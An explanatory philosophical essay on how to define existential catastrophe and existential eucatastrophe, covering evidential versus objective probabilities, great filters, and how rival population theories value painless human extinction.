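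Imaging still counts a discovery's actual effects. Suppose the evidence would demoralise the resistance so much that a regime that could have fallen would survive in 60 per cent of cases. The 80 per cent of possibilities in which the regime is not yet permanent would then be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 = 43 on average, and expected value would fall to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 43 = 35.4. This 56 per cent loss makes the discovery a catastrophe at the lower threshold. That seems right, because here the news does help to make the dictatorship permanent.

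The comet case shows the difference between conditioning and imaging more clearly. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a comet is on course to kill everyone, and that a timely warning would give a 40 per cent chance of deflecting it. Without a warning, the expected value of the future is 99.99. Conditioning on a reliable warning reduces it to about 40, so the warning counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold. Imaging on the warning raises it slightly, to 99.994, if a false alarm does no harm. If the comet were there, everyone would die without the warning, so a definition that classes the warning as a disaster is hard to defend.

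The same consideration affects the baseline. Greaves notes that conditioning on X is natural if one conditions on C, but arguably misguided. Nothing we know of could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, so if we conditioned on that having happened, we would have to conclude that something very powerful was at work, and we might revise our estimate of how things were going in the rest of the universe. None of that is part of what humanity would lose by going extinct.

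### Is the takeover still a catastrophe?

With imaging, the definition no longer counts the discovery as a catastrophe, but it still has to count the takeover as one. Suppose that shortly before the takeover, the public had good reason to value the future at nearly 100. Imaging on the proposition that this regime takes over gives 81, a loss of only 19 per cent, because on the public's evidence the regime will probably fall. Imaging on the proposition that a permanent regime takes over gives 5, a loss of 95 per cent. Both propositions are true of the same coup. Greaves includes permanence when she says that such a takeover should count even if people always have reason to expect recovery, and under that description her definition does count it. But people watching the coup on television could say only that it would be an existential catastrophe if it proved permanent.

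The inner core knew beforehand that the regime would be permanent. Given their evidence, the proposition "this regime takes over" already implies a loss of 95 per cent of expected value, even though it doesn't mention permanence. The rebels and the dictators can therefore disagree about whether the coup, described this way, is an existential catastrophe, and both can be right given what they know.

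There may not be a single answer even for one evaluator. If a body of evidence can permit more than one set of credences, which some philosophers deny, then Greaves says some claims about existential catastrophe will be true relative to one permitted set and false relative to another. In the example, the expected loss from the takeover is 95 points multiplied by the probability that the regime is permanent, so it passes the 50 per cent threshold when that probability is above about 53 per cent. If the evidence allowed any probability from 40 to 60 per cent, two reasonable people with the same information could classify the takeover differently.

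### Objective chances

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had hoped to avoid this dependence on evidence. They wrote that they had objective probabilities in mind, and explained in the online discussion that they chose these so that discoveries would not count as catastrophes. They left open what objective probabilities are, though one of them offered the personal view that an objective probability is something like the average of the subjective probabilities of many hypothetical observers. A critic doubted that averaging subjective guesses could yield anything objective. The reply was that this would require an objective measure over possible observers, and that to define existential risk one could forget the word "objective" and imagine an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

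That suggestion fixes a single observer as the evaluator. Whether it gives the right verdict on Secret Lock-in depends on what she knows. If she knows what the control technology can do, the takeover reduces expected value to about 5, and the later discovery does not change it. If she knows only what the public knows, expected value is again 81. If she knows everything, she also knows how things will turn out, and the definition becomes ex post.

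Greaves develops the idea by using chances, which are probabilities that belong to the world and not to anyone's evidence. There is no longer any need for a special kind of supposing, because the chance that a dictatorship will last can rise to nearly 1 without anyone noticing. We can simply compare two times. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t1 and a later time t2 if and only if

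E[V, chances at t1] − E[V, chances at t2] > α × (E[V, chances at t1] − E[V, chances at t1, imaged on X])

(The formula in Greaves's 2023 working paper has t2 in the final term, but her verbal definition uses the fraction as of t1.) In Secret Lock-in, the takeover now reduces expected value from nearly 100 to about 5, however we describe the takeover, and the discovery does not change expected value further.

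This cannot work if chances are the probabilities that fundamental physics gives to each possible future. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, so expected value never changes and no existential catastrophe ever happens. Some philosophers think that the chances of fundamental physics are the only chances. Greaves disagrees, since there is a legitimate sense in which a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if physics determines how it lands. She also cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". The best theories of political systems might include such a chance whatever the state of the underlying particles. She calls these macrotheoretical chances because they come from theories at a higher level than microphysics.

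Such theories include chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences, and they can assign different chances to the same event. A political theory that covered only armies, popular support and the economy might give the secret regime the same chance of falling as earlier dictatorships. A theory that also covered its technology would give it almost no chance of falling. Greaves reasonably assumes that the true description would include the technology, but this is one choice among several.

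The comet suggests that the choice is hard. It may have been on course for Earth for centuries before anyone could have seen it. If we use the theories of astronomy, the chance of an impact was close to 1 throughout that time, so the expected value of humanity's future was already close to 0 and the impact destroyed almost none of it. The catastrophe happened when a gravitational nudge put the comet on its path, possibly before humans existed. A commenter in the 2015 discussion accepted something like this, saying that if the bad news is correct, the catastrophic event has already happened. That is a strange thing to say about an asteroid or comet impact, a standard example of an existential catastrophe. A less detailed theory that ignored the orbits of undiscovered comets would date the catastrophe to the impact. But if we may ignore a comet because nobody has seen it, we need a reason not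 to ignore the dictators' secret technology.

Greaves sees three ways the problem could turn out. There might be a privileged level of description. Existential catastrophe might be relative to a level, so that an event could count as one from the standpoint of politics but not of astronomy. Or we might have to abandon the approach and use evidential probabilities instead. She finds the first two plausible at first sight but thinks both need more work.

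### Old catastrophes

Evidential probabilities raise their own problem when people already know about an event. Suppose that a permanent totalitarian regime took over in 2010 and that everyone has known this since. In 2023, someone says that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Her evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it occurred changes none of her probabilities, whether she conditions or images. Expected value therefore does not fall, and the definition implies that her claim is false.

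The same difficulty arises with future events. Once astronomers are certain that an unstoppable comet will hit and wipe out humanity, supposing that it hits doesn't change the expected value of the future, so the definition doesn't count human extinction as a catastrophe relative to their evidence.

Greaves's direct reply is that the label is relative to a time. In 2023 the takeover *is* not an existential catastrophe, but it *was* one relative to the evidence people had before it occurred, and this is what the speaker means. She adds that Bayesian accounts of science face a similar difficulty, the problem of old evidence. On these accounts, a fact supports a theory by making it more probable, but a fact that scientists already knew has a probability of 1 and cannot raise the probability of anything. Yet physicists took the orbit of Mercury to support Einstein's theory of gravity, though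 they had known of its peculiarities for decades. Greaves argues that there must be some good answer to that problem, and that a similar answer should work for old catastrophes.

The direct reply works well for 2010, when many people had evidence about humanity's prospects, but less well for the distant past. When someone in the online discussion asked for an example of a past existential catastrophe, a commenter suggested the Toba supervolcano, which by a much-disputed account left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans some 74,000 years ago. Another commenter doubted that it had destroyed most expected value, since humanity survived, but conceded the point when told to judge it from before the event. But nobody alive then could have had a view about humanity's long-term future, and whether the eruption was a near-disaster or a full one does not seem to depend on a hunter-gatherer's evidence.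 We could instead use what a modern geologist would have concluded if she had been there, but that again means choosing an imaginary observer. The chance version doesn't need one, because it compares the chances before and after the eruption.

Another suggestion in the discussion was to judge past prospects by present information. After the discovery in Secret Lock-in, people would say that the future had been worth about 5 ever since the takeover, and that the discovery did not lower its value. But present information also includes how the gamble turned out. If the regime in the escape-hatch case took over and then fell to a lucky rebellion, people looking back would conclude that the takeover had reduced the future's value very little, which is the ex post verdict.

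Greaves tentatively prefers evidential probabilities with counterfactual imaging, together with the condition that the loss is permanent. She says it is "somewhat unclear" whether chances would be better, and she leans against them because of the complication of choosing a level of description. She allows that a reader who minds this less, or who worries more about old catastrophes, could reasonably choose chances. She also keeps the ex post definition as an alternative.

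Her own version is also relative to an evaluator and a time, and how it classifies the takeover depends on how we describe the takeover. Relativity to an evaluator is easier to accept when people are deciding what to prevent, since they can only act on their own evidence, than when historians or survivors want to say what happened.

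## The origin of life and other great turns for the better

When rebels overthrow a dictatorship that had a 99 per cent chance of lasting, the expected value of the future rises from about 1 to about 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this kind of event a "eucatastrophe", a word they borrowed from J. R. R. Tolkien. He had joined the Greek prefix *eu-*, meaning "good", to "catastrophe" in its old sense of a sudden turn. The word appears in an essay he developed from a 1939 lecture and published in 1947. Flieger explains in *On Fairy Stories* that Tolkien used it for the unexpected turn that gives a fairy story its happy ending. Such a turn has its full effect only if disaster seemed likely.

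Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event that leaves expected value much higher than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The definition drops Tolkien's condition that disaster must threaten first, and it does not require anyone to be present to feel relief.

Greaves requires an increase comparable to or greater than the existing expected value of humanity's future. This matches the test for catastrophes, where losing half can be enough, because if one event cuts expected value from 100 to 50, another has to double it to make up the loss. Greaves also considers requiring a gain of "many times" the existing value, which is closer to the tenfold increase needed to reverse a loss of 90 per cent. Escape from the dictatorship passes either test.

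### How lucky was life?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that the world has probably already seen at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life. They add multicellular life and intelligence "to the extent that they were not inevitable", and the same condition applies to the origin of life. Suppose that a planet's future is worth nothing unless life arises there. If life had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever arising, its appearance multiplied the expected value of the planet's future by 1,000, but if the chance was 90 per cent, its appearance raised expected value by only 11 per cent. The relevant chance is that of life ever arising on the planet. If life began in one pool but would otherwise have begun in another a million years later, the first event made little difference.

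The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that some of the steps leading to humans were very improbable. Intelligent life took over 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the warming Sun may make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. There is no obvious reason why evolution should need about as long as a star provides. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do probably produce it late in the time available.

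In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) statistically modelled the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They deliberately assumed very little at the start about how long each transition takes, even to within an order of magnitude, and corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where all four happened. They found that the expected time for the transitions is longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Their model leaves out multicellular life, which they note may have evolved independently more than 40 times. That makes it a much weaker candidate for a eucatastrophe, although some biologists think that multicellular animals evolved only once.

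Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow that their conclusion could fail if something other than luck explained the long delays. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) propose such an explanation in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They suggest that no step was intrinsically improbable, but that several had to wait until the Earth's surface became hospitable. They don't claim to have refuted Carter. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends his model as the simplest explanation of why we see no intelligent life elsewhere, though Mills and colleagues point out that astronomers have searched only a little of the sky. If Mills and colleagues are right, the origin of life may have been so likely that it hardly raised expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's "probably" therefore depends on an unsettled question in biology.

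### Passing a great filter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's most general example is passing a "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for one or more very unlikely steps between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. Hanson listed nine steps on this path, eight of them in the Earth's past. Passing a filter always counts as an existential eucatastrophe, because an event that was unlikely beforehand and necessary for everything afterwards must multiply expected value.

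Passing one filter can be more important than passing another that is equally unlikely. Suppose there are three filters, each with a 1 per cent chance of passage, and that a planet that passes all three has a future worth 100. A planet's expected value is 0.0001 at the start, 0.01 after the first filter, 1 after the second and 100 after the third. Each passage multiplies expected value by 100, but the first adds less than 0.01 and the last adds 99.

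The filter may still lie ahead of us. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that it could be the difficulty of surviving our own technology. Mills and colleagues describe an odd consequence of Hanson's reasoning. Finding traces of ancient life on Mars would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and so make it more likely that the filter lies ahead. Like the discovery that a dictatorship is permanent, this would be evidence about humanity's prospects but would not itself damage them. For the same reason, finding that Mars had always been sterile would be good news but not a eucatastrophe.

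Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates. Her future candidates are the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence. The industrial revolution is harder to classify than the others because it made possible enormous gains in population and living standards, but also nuclear weapons and the other technologies that now threaten extinction. Whether it raised the expected value of the long-term future depends on how likely humanity was to thrive without it and how likely humanity is to survive its consequences.

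### Compared with what?

Suppose that humanity has a 1 per cent chance of settling space, and that its future is worth 100 if it does and 10 if it does not. If it never does, has there been an existential catastrophe? Humanity has ended up 90 points short of the best possible future, but only 0.9 points below the expected value, which was 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as using the best possible future as its baseline. On that reading, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, so the lesson that we should seek eucatastrophes is not really new. Their own definition uses present expectations as the baseline, so missing an unlikely benefit is not a catastrophe, much as people don't ordinarily call a losing lottery ticket a financial disaster.

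The choice of baseline makes no difference to someone who decides by expected value, because raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point is worth 0.9 points on either baseline. It matters to someone who gives special priority to preventing existential catastrophes, because that priority covers the effort to settle space only on the best-possible baseline. The baseline also affects whether a future that is good but far from the best counts as a catastrophe, which a later section discusses.

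Under the expected-value definition, a failure can count as a large loss even when success was unlikely. If a lifeless planet has a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing life, and a living planet's future is worth 100, the lifeless planet's expected value is 0.1. If life never arises, all of that value is lost, which counts as a total loss because the definition measures losses as fractions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore need their other point, that it is more natural to think about events than about non-events. They find it clearer to say that the planet failed to achieve a eucatastrophe than to describe a catastrophe lasting for the billions of years in which nothing came to life.

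### When reducing risk and raising hope are the same thing

Greaves uses a simple model to ask how the two ideas are related. In it, S is some proposition about the future, such as that humanity settles space. The future is worth most if S is true, much less if S is false, and much less again if humanity goes extinct at once. She gives no figures, but the values above fit her model, with 100 for S, 10 for not-S and 0 for extinction.

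| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S | Change if not-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |

If the chance of S is 50 per cent, S would raise expected value by 82 per cent and not-S would reduce it by the same amount. S then counts as an existential eucatastrophe if a gain need only be comparable to the existing value, and not-S counts as an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of 50 per cent. Any act that makes S more likely makes not-S less likely by the same amount, so it both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope.

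If S is 99 per cent likely, it is practically the status quo. Not-S would then be a catastrophe, destroying 90 per cent of expected value, while S would add less than 1 per cent, too little to be a eucatastrophe. If S is only 1 per cent likely, it would be a eucatastrophe, multiplying expected value about ninefold, while not-S would reduce expected value by 8 per cent, too little to be a catastrophe. Each extra percentage point of probability for S is worth 0.9 points in every row, so the stakes are the same even though the labels change.

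Greaves's other reason for doubting the equivalence is that a failure to do something may not count as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is naturally an event, but never founding one is not. We could therefore call settlement an existential eucatastrophe without calling the failure to settle a catastrophe, whatever the probabilities. Greaves considers this use of "event" natural but not obligatory, and she notes that an event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

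But the chance of settlement could also dwindle from 50 per cent to 1 per cent over several centuries of neglect, without any single event causing the decline. Expected value would fall from 55 to 10.9, a loss of 80 per cent. The version of her definition that uses objective chances at two dates would count this as a catastrophe. So the importance of the distinction between events and non-events depends on which version of the definition we adopt.

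The model also has only two outcomes besides extinction, and a choice can make both the best and the worst outcomes more likely. One commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's online announcement imagined an alien craft that will soon be out of range. If we call it back, the aliens might destroy the Earth or raise us to their level of civilisation. Suppose our future is worth 50 if we stay silent, and calling gives a 30 per cent chance of extinction and a 70 per cent chance of a future worth 100. Calling raises expected value to 70 but creates a 30 per cent existential risk, so someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would stay silent.

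### Preparing for whatever comes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that people are already pursuing both strategies. Some try to identify and avert specific threats, which reduces existential risk. Others try to make the world "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe as seeking to increase existential hope. When they announced the paper online, they gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, as an example of the first approach and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) as an example of the second. They added that if MIRI was aiming to build a safe AI, it was also increasing existential hope.

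Greaves finds the connection between preparation and hope unclear. Robust preparation is neutral between avoiding catastrophes and achieving eucatastrophes, and if the obstacles ahead are mostly dangers, preparing for them is an indirect way of reducing existential risk. Her objection seems right as far as the quoted wording goes, since a society can be very good at getting past obstacles without ever making a great improvement.

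A reply in the online discussion suggests a better argument for the second strategy. It says that concentrating on risks may draw too much attention to measures that address them directly, when it would be better to aim at "a positive intermediate state". A wiser and more cooperative world might handle dangers better and also be more likely to reach the very good futures. This is a reason to think about hope when looking for things to do, but preparation still reduces risk as well as raising hope.

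Another commenter doubted that any existential eucatastrophes remain. If every civilisation that avoids extinction eventually reaches the same advanced technology and expands through space, then survival is nearly all that matters and little further improvement is possible. In the model, S would then be about 99 per cent likely given survival. Greaves leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people can do much to bring about.

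### Existential hope outside philosophy

The term is now most prominent in the work of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. In 2018 Clearer Thinking presented the website ExistentialHope.com, whose founder, Allison Duettmann, wanted people to move from fatalism to "intelligent optimism". The project now has a newsletter, a podcast and a fellowship for early-career scientists and entrepreneurs. Ord gave one of the opening talks for an earlier Foresight programme, according to the Foresight Institute's *Existential Risk, Existential Hope*.

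*What if the future could actually be good?*, from the Existential Hope project, defines existential hope as the belief that people can build a future in which humanity flourishes as well as survives. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it as a chance rather than a belief, so it could be high even if everyone were pessimistic, and more optimism would raise it only if it led people to do something useful. The project's examples are also broader than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. They include carbon removal and the prevention of age-related illness, which would be very good for many people but might not come close to doubling the expected value of humanity's whole future.

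The overlap is greater in Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, whose stated purpose is to map the futures worth aiming for and the breakthroughs needed to reach them. Several fields it covers, such as AI and space, are also on Greaves's list of future candidates. Someone who worked out which breakthroughs would greatly improve the long-term future, and made them more likely, would raise existential hope in the original sense.

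SJ Beard, a researcher at CSER whose book *Existential Hope: Facing Our Future When the Signs Look Bad* came out in 2025, uses the term differently again. Beard's existential hope is the possibility that humanity is the first species on Earth able to foresee its own annihilation and shape its future to avoid it. This is closer to the 2015 definition in that a possibility can have a probability, but Beard hopes that a catastrophe will be avoided. In Greaves's model, avoiding a catastrophe counts as existential hope only if humanity's survival is unlikely to begin with. If survival is likely, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would describe the same work as reducing existential risk.

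## Painless extinction under rival theories of population

The scale used so far gives extinction 0 and a thriving future 100, which assumes that survival is better. Some theories of population deny this, even if everyone in the future would have a good life. Vinding (2022) points out that people may think extinction is bad because they picture violence, frustrated preferences or a violation of consent, none of which it has to involve. A fair test therefore needs a case of extinction with nothing else wrong with it. Suppose everyone now alive freely decides not to have children, and they all live exactly as well as they would have otherwise until humanity dies out.

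Let a unit be a billion people. So far 100 units have lived, including 7 units alive now, each with a lifetime welfare of 50. If humanity carries on, another 1,000 units will live good lives, each with a welfare of 40. The table scores extinction against this future, and against a second version in which future welfare is 60.

| Theory | What it measures | Humanity ends | Future at 40 | Future at 60 |
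|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Everyone's welfare, added up | 5,000 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
| Average view | Welfare per person | 50 | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Critical-level view, level 45 | Each person's welfare minus 45, added up | 500 | −4,500 | 15,500 |
| Strict person-affecting view | Welfare of people now alive | 350 | 350 | 350 |

On the total view, extinction loses 40,000 in welfare, eight times all the welfare there has been so far. The average and critical-level views rank extinction above a future at 40 but below a future at 60. The strict person-affecting view ranks extinction and survival equally in every case. If everyone instead died painlessly tonight, and each living person lost 20 of their lifetime welfare, the loss on the strict view would be 140, or 40 per cent of all the welfare that counts on that view. The rankings on the other three views would not change.

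### The total view and the average view

On the total view, extinction is a disaster mainly because so many people might otherwise live. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, puts the possible number at 10 million billion or more. A one-in-a-million chance of that many lives has an expected value of 10 billion lives, more than are alive today. Totalists count these lives because they would be good for the people who lived them. In her survey of population axiology, Greaves notes that it would be puzzling if merely adding people who were glad to be alive and hurt nobody made the world worse. Totalists go further and hold that adding such people makes the world better.

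The standard objection to the total view is that enough lives barely worth living would outweigh any number of excellent ones, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Owen Clifton raises a related objection about extinction in a paper whose abstract Queen's University has posted. He argues that a dystopia can contain more total happiness than a utopia, so the total view cannot explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one. For example, 100,000 units of people living under a dictatorship at a welfare of 0.5 would have a total value of 50,000, compared with 40,000 for the 1,000 units at 40.

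A totalist can answer that the dictatorship is still far worse than freedom for a population of the same size, but must still accept that extinction would be worse than the vast dictatorship. Some totalists do accept verdicts like this. Greaves reports that Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer trace the feeling of repugnance to biases in how people think about such cases. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives is also one way to escape every impossibility theorem in her survey.

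The average view avoids Clifton's objection, since adding 100,000 units at 0.5 would lower the average to almost zero. But it ranks adding ten billion people whose lives are worse than nothing above adding a trillion people with good lives, an example of what philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding 10 units of people with a welfare of −20 would lower the average from 50 to 43.6, while adding the 1,000 units at 40 would lower it to 40.9. Anyone who appeals to the average view to show that painless extinction would be no loss has to explain why this result doesn't discredit the view.

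What the average view implies also depends on whose welfare is averaged. Tarsney and Thomas show that with a large enough background population, which our choices do not affect, the average view converges with an additive view. Suppose we include 10,000 units of past animals with a welfare of 10 each. The overall average is then 10.4 if humanity ends and 13.1 if it continues at 40, so survival is better on this view. With so many background lives, the average view works almost like a critical-level view with the level at about 10. A defender could include only human beings in the average, but would need a reason to leave out other creatures whose lives can go well or badly.

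Greaves also describes a compromise, the variable value view, on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. The value of a population of n units is its average welfare multiplied by a function of n that rises quickly at first and then levels off. A simple example is n/(n + k), which levels off later when k is larger. Extinction then has a value of 5,000/(100 + k), and survival at 40 has a value of 45,000/(1,100 + k). Survival is better if k is above 25, and extinction is better if k is below 25. It is hard to see how we could determine whether k is 20 or 30.

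### Good lives that fall below the line

A critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as usually stated, because lives barely worth living fall below the critical level and adding them makes the outcome worse. If the level is 45, each life at 40 also makes the outcome worse, by 5 points. The more such people there would be, the stronger the case for extinction. For a future of a million units, the margin in favour of extinction would be 5 million, a thousand times larger than in the example.

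Greaves argues that every choice of critical level has an unwelcome implication. A level of 2 makes extinction a loss of 38,000, but then for any population with splendid lives, a large enough population at 2.1 is better. A level of 45 makes that result easier to accept, but 100 units of people at −4 would lower the total by only 4,900, while the 1,000 units at 40 lower it by 5,000. On this view, it would therefore be better to add the hundred billion people, whose lives are not worth living. Whether humanity should continue in this example depends on whether the critical level is above or below 40, and the idea of a critical level does not settle that.

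Some theorists replace the critical level with a range, say from 30 to 50. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* explains that, on these critical-range views, adding a life within the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, meaning neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If future lives would fall within the range, painless extinction would be neither a loss nor a gain. Many people who hold person-affecting views want to say this about any good life not yet begun.

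### Nobody to complain

Their idea usually takes the form of the Asymmetry, which says that we ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and that we may, but need not, create people who would certainly have good lives. Thomas explains the motivation in terms of complaints. Someone we bring into a bad life has a complaint against us, but if we don't create a person who would have been happy, no such person exists to complain. In the example, the people who would have accounted for the 1,000 units never live, so they are not victims of the decision to have no children.

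Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, also denies that it matters, from an impersonal point of view, exactly when humanity disappears. He thinks it is reasonable to want successors, but as a local and personal concern. Opponents reply that it is simply obvious that humanity's survival would be better. Knutsson (2015) endorses an answer from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, that this thought experiment brings in feelings about species, cultures and knowledge, which have no bearing on whether extra happy people make the world better. (Whether those things give us reasons of their own is the subject of the next section.)

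The strict view has problems beyond its treatment of extinction. If only people now alive count, then a future in which everyone is blissful and one in which everyone's life is hell are equally good, provided that none of those people exists yet. Greaves finds this "obviously absurd". The view also implies that a dictatorship that took over in 2200 would not make the future any worse.

A less strict version, necessitarianism, counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose. Greaves objects that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available, and the possibility of extinction illustrates this. Suppose the same 1,000 units of future people will exist under either of two energy policies, with a welfare level of 40 under the first and 10 under the second, and the second is slightly better for people now alive. A necessitarian will choose the first, because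 future people would have 30,000 less total welfare under the second. If having no more children becomes a third option, the future people no longer exist under every option. Their welfare no longer counts, so the second policy becomes better than the first, even if nobody wants the third option.

Thomas constructs a theory without these results. When two outcomes differ in size, the welfare of people who exist in both counts in full. The welfare of other people also counts, up to the number of such people in the smaller outcome. Surplus people in the larger outcome count only if their lives would be bad. In the example, the 1,000 units of happy people do not count when we compare survival with extinction, because all of them are surplus. Their welfare counts when we compare a free future at 40 with a dictatorship in which 1,000 units of different people live at 5. The loss there is 35,000,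 which is 250 times the loss if everybody alive died painlessly tonight.

On this theory, a lasting dictatorship is a far greater catastrophe than extinction, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. The theory's verdicts also can't be represented on a scale from 0 to 100. We ought to choose the free future over the dictatorship, but in a choice between extinction and one of these futures, we may choose either option if the living lose nothing either way. On a scale, extinction would therefore have to tie with both futures, which would then tie with each other. Thomas notes that expected utility theory assumes that rankings are transitive, so it has no completely straightforward application here. His own rule weighs expected numbers of people and their expected total welfare in choices between two options. But the expected-value definition needs a value for each possible future,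 and someone who accepts the Asymmetry may not have such values.

Another objection is that the Asymmetry favours extinction too strongly. Any long future will include some bad lives, and the people who live them will have complaints, while an empty future has none. Thomas replies using Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. Happy lives cannot require us to continue the species, but they might justify doing so despite the bad lives. Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, argues that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the sort of neutrality involved, namely that a bad addition and a neutral one must together be bad, as they would be if neutral additions counted for zero. He thinks anyone who accepts the Asymmetry has strong independent reason to reject that assumption.

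The neutrality of extra lives cannot mean that adding them leaves an outcome exactly as good, since a person added at 5 and the same person added at 100 would then be equally good additions. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, says that the parties all take neutrality to mean incommensurability, and she follows John Broome in calling such neutrality "greedy", because it swallows up gains and losses to people who already exist. Her argument works on the present example. Compare two outcomes:

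- In the first, everyone alive dies painlessly tonight, losing 140 in total, and there are no more people.
- In the second, everyone alive lives out their life, and the 1,000 units of future people live at 40.

Survival seems clearly better, but neutrality about adding happy people implies that it isn't. In a third possible outcome, the living fare as badly as in the first and the 1,000 units live at 41. This outcome has the same number of people as the second and 860 more total welfare, so it is better than the second if we compare populations of equal size by total welfare. If the second were better than the first, the third would be too. But the third differs from the first only in containing extra happy people, so under neutrality it is not better. The second therefore isn't better than the first either, even though the living have 140 more welfare in it.

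Someone who adopted neutrality to avoid caring about trillions of possible people can no longer say that it would be worse if everyone alive died tonight. Steele finds this the most disturbing implication of neutrality, though she thinks some version of neutrality may yet be defensible. The strict view, which leaves future people out, does allow one to say that everyone dying tonight would be worse, but it is also indifferent to how future people's lives go.

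Someone unsure which theory is right might weigh them by how plausible each one is. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that if she maximises expected moral value, then as the number of lives grows she will increasingly side with the total and critical-level views, even if she thinks both unlikely. Those two views disagree in this case, so that result doesn't settle it. If she is sure that one of them is right, and counts a point of welfare equally on both, she should favour survival when her confidence in the total view is above 1 in 9, because survival is better by 40,000 points on the total view and worse by 5,000 on the critical-level view.

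### Animals, and extinction as a yardstick

The calculations so far leave out what humans do to other species. Some people think that extinction would be good even on the total view once this harm is included. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* reports Todd May's argument that humans inflict too much torment on too many animals, and that this is too certain to continue and will probably increase. David Benatar has said that it would be better if there were no more people and no more conscious life. If a human future at welfare level 40 contained 40,000 in total human welfare but reduced animal welfare by 60,000, survival would make the world worse by 20,000.

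May's argument includes a forecast, and a defender of survival can dispute it without denying that humans now treat animals terribly. Suppose animals would lose the 60,000 if present practices lasted for the whole human future, and almost nothing if people soon abandoned them. Extinction is then better in expectation only if the practices are more than two-thirds likely to last. A ban on factory farming would also prevent much of the harm without extinction. But as Mogensen observes, the way humans treat animals now may be evidence of how they will behave later, so the defender has to give reasons for expecting an improvement.

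This affects the expected-value definition, which uses extinction as its yardstick. Greaves concedes that the yardstick picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself enormously bad, which she assumes for simplicity. On the strict person-affecting view, everyone dying painlessly tonight is a loss of 140, so at the 50 per cent threshold any event in which living people lose more than 70 in total is an existential catastrophe. A long economic depression that took just over 10 points from each of them would qualify. If humanity instead died out because everyone stopped having children, the yardstick would be zero. On the average and critical-level views in the example, extinction is an improvement, so the yardstick has the wrong sign.

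Greaves thinks that people who reject the assumption will probably still want a concept of existential catastrophe, and will apply it to something like a permanent totalitarian takeover. The yardstick they should use instead depends on why they think extinction is not so bad. If the reason is its effect on animals, she suggests using only the intrinsic value of the human lives that extinction would prevent, which is 40,000 in the example. A takeover that reduced future people's welfare from 40 to 5 and changed nothing for animals would lose 35,000, or 87.5 per cent of the yardstick. It would be an existential catastrophe at the 50 per cent threshold but not quite at the 90 per cent one. Human extinction would not be a catastrophe, since on May's assumptions it brings a gain.

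Someone who holds the average view has no equally natural substitute, because on that view the human lives that extinction prevents would make things worse. She could use the distance between the likely future and some very bad one, but she would have to say which bad one.

### Whether people judge extinction uniquely bad

Greaves's assumption is controversial among philosophers, and surveys suggest that most people accept it only under certain conditions. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first surveyed 183 Americans, and 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. When the researchers asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was close to neutral (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7).

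They then adapted a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Choosing the last two means judging extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did. He had expected most people to disagree.

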